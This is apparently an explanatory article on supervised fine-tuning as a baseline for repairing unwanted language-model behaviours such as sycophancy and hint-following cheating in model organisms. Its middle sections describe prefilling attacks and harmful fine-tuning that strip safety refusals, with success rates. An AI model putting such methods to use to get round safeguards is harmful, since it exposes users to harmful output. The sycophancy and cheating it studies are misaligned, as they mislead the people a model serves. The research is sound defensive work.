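# Supervised fine-tuning of language models as a baseline for reducing unwanted behaviours

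## What supervised fine-tuning is and how it serves as a baseline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a trained language model behaves. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with the answer they want, and train the model further until it predicts those answers. Companies use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It is also the usual way to remove unwanted behaviours, such as backing down whenever a user expresses doubt. Researchers who propose a more targeted method therefore tend to use SFT as the baseline that the new method has to beat, ideally on the same data and budget. The strength of the evidence from such a comparison depends heavily on how well the researchers carried out the SFT.

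### Where SFT falls in the making of a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it and repeats this step until it has a complete answer. For each prediction, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The logits depend on the text and on the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts, so changing the model's behaviour permanently means changing some of its weights. Modern models have billions to trillions of weights, most of them arranged in large matrices.

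Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of general text. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and Lambert describes it in *Lecture 2* as the first step of post-training. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

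In practice, SFT and reinforcement learning differ in what the developer must supply. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), SFT suits a task if someone can write the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise it. For many unwanted behaviours, the right answer is easy to write. For example, anyone who can tell that a model caved in to a doubtful user can also write what it should have replied.

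SFT differs from pretraining mainly in its scale, data and settings. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that both use the same loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, but pretraining applies it at a much larger scale. Lambert gives a typical learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.00001 for SFT, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining, and batches of about 256 sequences, compared with 1,024 to 2,048.

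### The loss and its gradient

The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. Let $w_{n,t}$ be the token at position $t$ of training example $n$, prompt included, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$. Then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n}\sum_{t} m_{n,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(w_{n,t}\mid w_{n,<t}).$$

The mask $m_{n,t}$ is 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for answer tokens, and $M$ counts the answer tokens. The model still reads the prompt, but training does not push it to predict the prompt's tokens. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) writes its loss in this masked form and modifies it for negative examples. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of zero corresponds to a probability of 1.

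Averaging over tokens gives long answers more weight than short ones. A 300-token explanation carries a hundred times the weight of a three-token reply, even when the first word of the reply decides whether the model has misbehaved. Some implementations weight by example instead, though No Starch Press regards the token-level default as adequate for most uses.

The same loss has a second description. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes it as the cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch between two distributions) between the model's prediction and a "one-hot" target, which puts probability 1 on the token in the training answer and 0 on every other token. This form makes the gradient easy to read. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. For the logits $z$ at a single position it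 is

$$\nabla_z L = p - e_{y},$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ the one-hot target. The derivation in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) takes two lines. The loss at that position is $-z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$; the derivative of the first term is −1 for the target token and 0 for all others, and the derivative of the second term with respect to any logit is that token's probability.

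An invented example shows what this amounts to. Suppose a model has answered a factual question correctly and the user asks "Are you sure?" The model gives "Apologies" a probability of 0.90 as its next word, "Yes" 0.08, and everything else 0.02 (treated here as one token). The training answer begins with "Yes". The loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. Now subtract the gradient from the logits once, a step of size 1:

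| Next token | Probability before | Target | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apologies" | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 | 0.624 |
| "Yes" | 0.08 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.342 |
| All else | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | 0.033 |

"Yes" has risen to about 0.34 and the loss has fallen to 1.07 nats. A second step of the same size would take "Yes" to about 0.64. The upward push on the target token equals 1 minus its probability, so it shrinks as the prediction improves. The downward push on each other token is proportional to the probability the model gave it, so nearly all of it falls on "Apologies" here. Training would also push down an equally good opening such as "Certainly", because a one-hot target treats every word except the recorded one as wrong.

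The example leaves out that training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting the weights. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the one-token case first, then adds a kernel for the general case, a term that describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs on another. The weights that produce "Apologies" after "Are you sure?" also help produce answers to many other prompts, so those answers may change too.

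The loss depends on which words the training answer contains, not on the reason for giving it, so any change to the weights that makes those words more likely will reduce it. In the invented case, a model could come to say "Yes" because it has learned to keep its answer when the user offers no new evidence. It could equally learn to say "Yes" after every "Are you sure?", even when its first answer was false. Both models would have the same loss on this example. Only further examples could separate them, such as ones where the first answer was wrong and the training answer admits it. The result of SFT therefore depends mostly on the choice of examples, and No Starch Press warns that a model will pick up whatever behaviour the data contains, intended or not.

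During SFT the model also predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing, whereas in use it continues from its own output. After the single step above, "Apologies" still has a probability of 0.62. If the model produces it, it has not been trained to recover, because no training answer began that way. Several of the rival methods are motivated by this weakness.

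### How many weights change, and how far the model moves

Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the model. It produces a second model as large as the original, and training takes a lot of memory because the optimiser (the program that computes the updates) keeps running statistics for each weight it adjusts.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with far fewer resources. The method, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $n_{\text{in}}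 n_{\text{out}}$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count, using a typical dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at that rank, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 weights and LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 1/256 as many. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the model then runs as fast as before.

Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes while keeping accuracy about the same. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, full fine-tuning reached 73.8% and LoRA reached 73.4% or 74.0% depending on its size, with fluctuations of about half a point. However, these tests measure how well a model learns a task, so they provide little direct evidence about removing a behaviour. Hu and colleagues also do not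 expect a small rank to suffice everywhere, for example when the new task is in a language absent from pretraining.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result while adding conditions. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reports in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA does worse when developers apply it only to the attention layers (the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another), as Hu and colleagues did. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing those experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, a well-configured LoRA run uses about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. LoRA is still a form of SFT when it minimises the SFT loss. Many "SFT" baselines in the literature are LoRA runs, so readers have to check whether a paper used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

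How many weights changed is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed. For that, researchers often use the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the tuned model with those of the original, the reference model. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) gives it, for one position with preceding text $c$, as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid c)},$$

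with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. In the invented example the single step produces a KL divergence of about 0.29 nats. There the movement is the point of the exercise. The same 0.29 nats on a question about cooking would be a side effect, so a KL figure means little until one knows on which prompts the researchers measured it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the model near its starting point. The plain SFT loss has no such term, and what holds the model in place is mostly a small learning rate, a short run and the choice of data.

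### The methods that compete with SFT

Five alternatives to SFT recur in the comparisons. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input, such as a request to stand by correct answers, and leaves the weights unchanged. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but adds a vector to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its logits) to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Tuning of selected parts uses the ordinary SFT loss but updates only weights that seem responsible for the behaviour. Gradient-ascent unlearning maximises the loss on recorded examples of the bad behaviour to make them less likely, often while training normally on good examples to preserve other abilities. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes each answer more likely if it scored above the group's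 average and less likely if it scored below.

For SFT, the developer needs only examples of good answers. Gradient ascent requires examples of the misbehaviour, GRPO requires a reliable scoring rule, and steering and selective tuning require some knowledge of where in the network the behaviour arises.

That modest requirement is much of the reason SFT became the default comparison. SFT is also cheap. No Starch Press estimates that tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples, with three passes through the data, takes 10 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and costs $20 to $50. Writing the examples can cost far more, but a research team that has gathered data for its own method often has most of them already. The software is available too, because developers use SFT in building nearly every assistant. A new method therefore needs to improve on SFT to merit much attention,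 and Lambert advises practitioners to begin all post-training by finding out how much SFT alone can achieve.

### What a fair comparison requires

The argument holds only if the SFT run was done well. Most comparisons come from the inventors of the competing method, who have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the baseline. This need not involve bad faith. Even Hu and colleagues took many of their full fine-tuning scores for smaller models from earlier papers instead of rerunning those baselines, though they did match their set-up to those papers.

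Comparisons between SFT and other methods should start with equal data and an equal budget, but both are hard to define. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, gradient ascent and GRPO on models deliberately trained to misbehave (known as model organisms). Each method used the same number of prompts and weight updates. But in one experiment, SFT received a full worked solution to each question, while GRPO received only a score of +1 or −1 for each answer it tried. GRPO also generated four answers per prompt, which took computation that SFT did not use. Matching methods on one quantity leaves others unequal, so readers have to judge which differences are likely to matter.

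The quality of the examples also affects how well an SFT baseline performs. For a model whose misbehaviour had no identifiable trigger, He and colleagues could not write examples aimed at the fault, so they used general safety data instead. They tried three collections, found that 500 examples written by a Claude Opus model worked better than the same number from either of the others, and used those in the main comparison. If they had tried only the first collection, the SFT baseline would probably have looked worse for reasons that have little to do with SFT.

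The learning rate is the setting most likely to spoil an SFT baseline without anyone noticing. A rate that is too high erases general abilities and one that is too low leaves the behaviour unchanged, so either makes the competing method look better by comparison. This mistake is easy to make with LoRA. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and people often keep the old value when they switch. Thinking Machines Lab also finds that the best rate is roughly constant across ranks under the usual scaling of LoRA's correction, whereas *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* starts from the observation that it changes with rank. A paper that tried several learning rates for its SFT baseline is therefore more trustworthy than one that reused a single value from elsewhere.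 However, a reported sweep may cover a different stage of training. He and colleagues tried three learning rates for the later training with which they attempted to bring the misbehaviour back, which is not the same as tuning the SFT repair.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A random seed controls these choices, and researchers repeat the run with several seeds to see how much the results vary. In the cheating experiment of He and colleagues, a 20-billion-parameter model still followed planted wrong hints on 5.9% of questions after SFT and on 6.6% after GRPO. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.8 and 2.2 points, so a single run of each method could easily have put either one ahead.

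Finally, a single score is not enough to compare repair methods. He et al. separately measure suppression (how much of the behaviour is gone straight after the repair), durability (how much stays gone after further training) and general capability. On a 4-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent reduced the cheating rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But accuracy on questions that carried a hint fell to 0.7%, from 42.9% before the model was trained to cheat. After SFT, the model had a cheating rate of 3.9% and answered 45.6% of the hinted questions correctly. Ranking the two methods by cheating rate alone would have put gradient ascent above SFT.

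## What supervised fine-tuning changes in the weights

When SFT stops a model from misbehaving, it may have removed the computation that produced the behaviour, or it may have left that computation in place and added a small change that keeps it from affecting the answer. Both models would pass an ordinary test, but the old behaviour would return more easily in the model that still contained the computation. Most of the evidence suggests that SFT tends to leave the computation in place, at least with a low learning rate and ordinary examples. However, the most detailed experiments used very small models, and better training data removes some of the weaknesses found in larger ones.

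### How one training example reaches every layer

The gradient $p - e_y$ describes how the logits should change. Backpropagation calculates how each weight in the layers that produce those logits should change. The model first runs forward, from the first layer to the last, and the training program computes the loss. The program then goes through the layers in reverse order. At each layer, it calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in that layer's output, and it uses the result to make the same calculation for the layer before it.

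*Backward Lens* (2024) gives the gradient for a single weight matrix. If a layer takes the input vector $x$ and computes $z = xW$, then

$$\nabla_W L = x^{\top}\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

Each entry of the gradient is one entry of $x$ multiplied by one entry of the error signal $\delta$. With the invented values $x = (2, 0, 1)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -0.5)$, the gradient is

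$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights in the middle row don't change because their input was zero. Few inputs in a real network are exactly zero, so each answer token contributes some correction to almost every weight in every layer. The SFT loss does not confine these corrections to the weights that caused the misbehaviour.

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $\delta$, so the matrix has rank one and changes the layer's output in only one direction. A training batch adds up such matrices for thousands of tokens, each with its own $x$ and $\delta$, so the sum can reach full rank.

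### How many weights change, and by how much

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after each stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged, although all of them were trainable. They count direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning.

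The SFT loss is probably not the main reason for the difference, because SFT also changed only a small part of the network when it used filtered answers that the model itself had written. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small updates mainly to training data that resembles what the model would already produce, and they found that KL penalties had little effect. This fits the loss, since answers to which the model already assigns high probability produce only small corrections. Two SFT baselines with equally good answers could therefore change the network by different amounts, depending on who wrote the answers.

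The count is limited evidence about repairs because the SFT models in the comparison came from the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which normally uses far more data than removing one behaviour. A count also ignores the size of each change, and the changes are usually small. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the weights of tuned models stayed very close to their pretrained values.

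Researchers often use the singular value decomposition to describe how a whole matrix changes. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a pair of directions (the singular vectors) and a strength (the singular value). *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) applies it to LLaMA3-8B before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. The singular values largely overlapped, but the largest ones had grown. Hu and colleagues reported a similar result for LoRA in GPT-3, where the learned correction amplified directions that the original weights contained but did not emphasise. Both results suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features.

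Full fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights but spreads them over many directions. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones in two public chat models. In gemma-2b-it, the differences in the query projections, one type of attention matrix, had ranks of 2,039 to 2,046 out of a maximum of 2,048. In mistral-7b-it, the ranks ranged more widely, from 2,308 to 4,068 out of 4,096. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) followed full fine-tuning on computer code. They found that the rank of the change was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank at the earliest checkpoint, and grew with more data. The rank was higher in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, and higher in the middle of the network than at either end.

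Full fine-tuning makes a high-rank change to the weights, but LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change is often enough to alter behaviour. A high rank therefore does not show that a behaviour needs that many directions. Exact rank also counts a direction even if the matrix barely moved along it. Biderman and colleagues used a stricter measure, the number of directions that account for 90% of the variation, but their earliest checkpoint had already trained on 250 million tokens, while a repair may use a thousand examples.

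### How LoRA and full fine-tuning differ inside the matrices

Even where LoRA and full fine-tuning score equally on a task, they change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of these vectors still resembled a vector of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of them resembled none. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new vectors "intruder dimensions". Formally, a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

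$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. It may seem impossible for a vector to differ from every $x_i$, since together they span the whole space. But a vector that leans equally on 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix in versions of LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics. LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even at generous thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A LoRA run on mathematics with a rank of 2,048 produced none, so LoRA's low rank seems to be part of the cause.

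The number of intruder dimensions also depends on the training settings. LoRA multiplies its correction by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant the developer chooses. Intruder dimensions appeared at every rank when $\alpha$ was fixed at 8. Setting $\alpha = 2r$ produced fewer of them, with the same accuracy on the target task. Higher learning rates produced more of them in RoBERTa, a smaller and older model.

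Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to find out whether intruder dimensions have any effect. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reversed a third of the model's forgetting. Forgetting increased when they instead weakened an original singular vector of similar strength.

These results are in some tension with the claim that LoRA amplifies features already present in the weights, but both can be true. A correction may overlap with the original matrix more than chance would predict and still introduce a few strong new directions. Hu and colleagues' evidence for amplification came from a single layer of GPT-3, so it reveals little about how often new directions appear. None of these experiments tried to remove a behaviour. For repairs, they are mainly a reason to expect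 that LoRA and full fine-tuning will have different side effects even when they suppress the behaviour equally well.

### Does SFT remove an ability or cover it?

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an influential argument that fine-tuning covers abilities from pretraining rather than deleting them, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. To test this, they chose tasks simple enough to define the ability exactly. For some models they used Tracr, which translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained other small transformers on strings of symbols generated by a formal grammar.

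In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often certain letters occur in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter *a* and only 0.1% for *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every example right by counting the *a*'s and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well on strings with this difference and poorly on others. Jain and colleagues concluded that it still used its old ability to count *a* and had learned only a small transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper".

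Evidence from the model's internals supported this interpretation. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's accuracy at counting *a* and reduced its accuracy at counting *b*. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could still recover the number of *a*'s.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the model on its original task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning away from that task, the old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of examples with *b*. If *b* had been rare, as in the case that produced wrappers, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. The old ability therefore gave the model a head start, but only a modest one in the wrapper case.

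The learning rate also mattered, and wrappers were clearest when it was one-hundredth of the rate used in pretraining. At one-tenth, probes recovered less of the old ability when *b* had been rare. In the Tracr models, a larger learning rate combined with data that lacked the shortcut did change which letters the model attended to. Fine-tuning therefore covered the old ability partly because the learning rate was low and the data allowed a shortcut.

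Jain and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The figures below are the percentages of stories with a twist at each stage of this retraining, for two of the removal procedures at the higher learning rate and for a control model pretrained on data without twists.

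| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removal by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After the filtering procedure, 44% of the stories still had a twist, so it had failed before the retraining began. The procedure with randomisation provides better evidence because it brought twists down to the level of the control, and they then returned faster than the control could learn them. Nearly all the percentages in the full set of results are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each was probably calculated from a small number of stories.

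### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Larger chat models show a related weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of the model's replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, even a model without safety training usually completes the refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore make harmful answers rare by changing little beyond the first words.

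To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. They measured the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model at every token of that answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

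Users can exploit this if they are able to fix the first tokens of an answer, as anyone who runs an open-weight model can. With five tokens of a harmful answer in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. The reason is visible in how the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ breaks down:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

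Training can bring the product close to zero by making the first token $h_1$ unlikely, without changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. Ordinary SFT data encourages this, because people do not normally write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the scoring rule to penalise.

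Qi and colleagues addressed this gap with more SFT. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and trained the model only on the refusal. They also included harmless requests with the original model's own answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The success rate of the attack with five fixed tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request still succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

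Because this repair is itself SFT, the shallow effect must come largely from the usual choice of examples. An SFT baseline trained without examples of recovery will resist fixed openings less well than SFT can. He et al. accounted for this by including a version of the augmentation, which they call Prefix-SFT, among their baselines.

Qi and colleagues also studied what happens when someone fine-tunes a safe model on harmful examples. The first tokens of such examples have the highest loss, so they produce the largest gradients. After only six training steps, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. To slow this down, the researchers replaced the SFT loss with

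$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safe model before fine-tuning. The gradient at each token is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the safe model. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how fast it shrinks. Suppose that training has made a token 2.7 times as likely as before. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.24. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value for all tokens after the fifth, it is still about 0.95. The opening of the answer therefore soon stops moving while the rest continues to adapt.

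With 100 harmful examples, ordinary SFT raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9%, while the constrained loss held it to 4.6%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless tasks, the constraint had little effect on performance. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. This protection works only if whoever runs the training uses the constrained loss, so it suits companies that offer fine-tuning as a service but does little for open-weight models.

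The chat models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Their developers used reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so the KL measurements do not isolate the effect of SFT. Later work suggests that the depth of safety training depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training procedure with standard DPO on three models. The staged procedure suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO in total, and 2.7 times as strongly on average between token positions 20 and 100.

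Evidence also suggests that chat models represent harmfulness deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the activations at that point. These activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the longer the answers had run, while activations at ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal. After a harmful opening, models therefore seem to lack a link between this information and the choice of the next word.

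### Which weights carry a refusal

If safety training adds a thin layer over older behaviour, the weights responsible for refusals might be concentrated in a few places. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, using two safety-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a counterpart of the same design that lacked the safety training. They copied selected weights from each safety-tuned model into its counterpart and counted how many harmful requests the resulting hybrid refused. Each test set contained 30 requests that the safety-tuned model refused and its counterpart answered.

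| Safety-tuned model | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights transferred far more refusals in every comparison. Part of this advantage may reflect their number, since models of these designs have at least four times as many MLP weights as attention weights. The MLP weights also transferred an unwanted side effect. The hybrid with MLP weights from RealSafe-R1-7B refused 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the hybrid with that model's attention weights refused none.

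Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added one block at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most new refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, however, adding another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. Because the effect of one block depends on which others are present, it is hard to say that refusal is located in a particular set of weights. Zong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who used pruning to trace safety behaviour to about 3% of a model's parameters.

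These findings are compatible with SFT changing most of a model's weights, since only a small part of that change may affect refusals. Such concentration would help explain why later training can weaken refusals without being intended to. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes this weakening to drift and distortion in the internal representations that refusals depend on. It also builds on evidence that several related directions in the activations control refusal, so protecting a single direction may not be enough.

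### What would count as removal

Fast relearning is weak evidence on its own that SFT hid a behaviour without removing it, though researchers often treat it as a sign of this. A capable model can learn many simple behaviours quickly, including ones it never had. The test needs a control model that never had the behaviour, like the one in the TinyStories experiment. For a large model, such a control would usually require a second pretraining run on different data.

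Probes have a different problem, since finding information about a behaviour in the activations does not show that a tendency to misbehave has survived. A model that avoids plot twists may still need to represent what a twist is, and a model that refuses harmful requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones. Fixed openings give more convincing evidence because they can bring out the misbehaviour itself without further training. Ordinary safety training looks shallow on that test, but SFT with examples of recovery does much better.

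Experiments give mixed results on how well SFT's changes survive later training. He et al. found that SFT repairs were often easy to undo, but in one setting SFT resisted heavy retraining on the original misbehaviour better than their own method did. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that harmless SFT can also erase a desirable behaviour that earlier SFT had added. So when an old behaviour seems to resurface, part of the reason may be that later training easily overwrites what SFT added.

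### The traces of narrow training

Much of the evidence on repairing misbehaviour comes from model organisms, which misbehave because they were fine-tuned on narrow data. Minder and colleagues found that such training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of general text and subtracted the original's activations in a middle layer from the tuned model's. They then averaged the differences separately at each of the first five tokens.

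These average differences revealed what the training data had been about. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cake baking, it responded to a request for a joke with text about baking. They also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

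Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always shifting its activations towards that theme. To test this, they replaced the shifted component in the tuned model with its original value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they examined. The loss on general text fell in two of them, as one would expect if the shift had been harming other predictions. The result was unclear in the third, a Gemma model, because its activations had changed so much overall.

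Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the effect. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the target topic weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Mixing also sometimes made the models learn the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The kind of broad fine-tuning that produces chat models left little or no trace.

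An SFT repair that uses a thousand examples of one kind is also narrow training, so it may leave its own constant shift, although Minder and colleagues did not test repairs. Their findings also limit what researchers can learn from model organisms about SFT as a baseline. If part of an organism's misbehaviour comes from a constant shift, a repair may succeed largely by cancelling that shift. The same repair could work less well on a behaviour that a model learned through long training on varied data. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training model organisms, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour.

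## Sycophancy: tuning the whole model or selected parts of it

Full fine-tuning adjusts most of a model's weights, but a particular fault may depend on only a few of them. An alternative is to find those few and train only them. Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly on sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of the truth. In the best-known comparison, from 2024, training about 4% of a model's attention heads reduced sycophancy slightly more than full fine-tuning did and caused far less damage to other abilities. However, the paper's control experiments suggest that much of the benefit came from changing the model less, and only part from choosing the right heads. In a rerun from August 2026, ordinary SFT with LoRA did at least as well as the targeted method.

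### Separating the truth from the user's opinion

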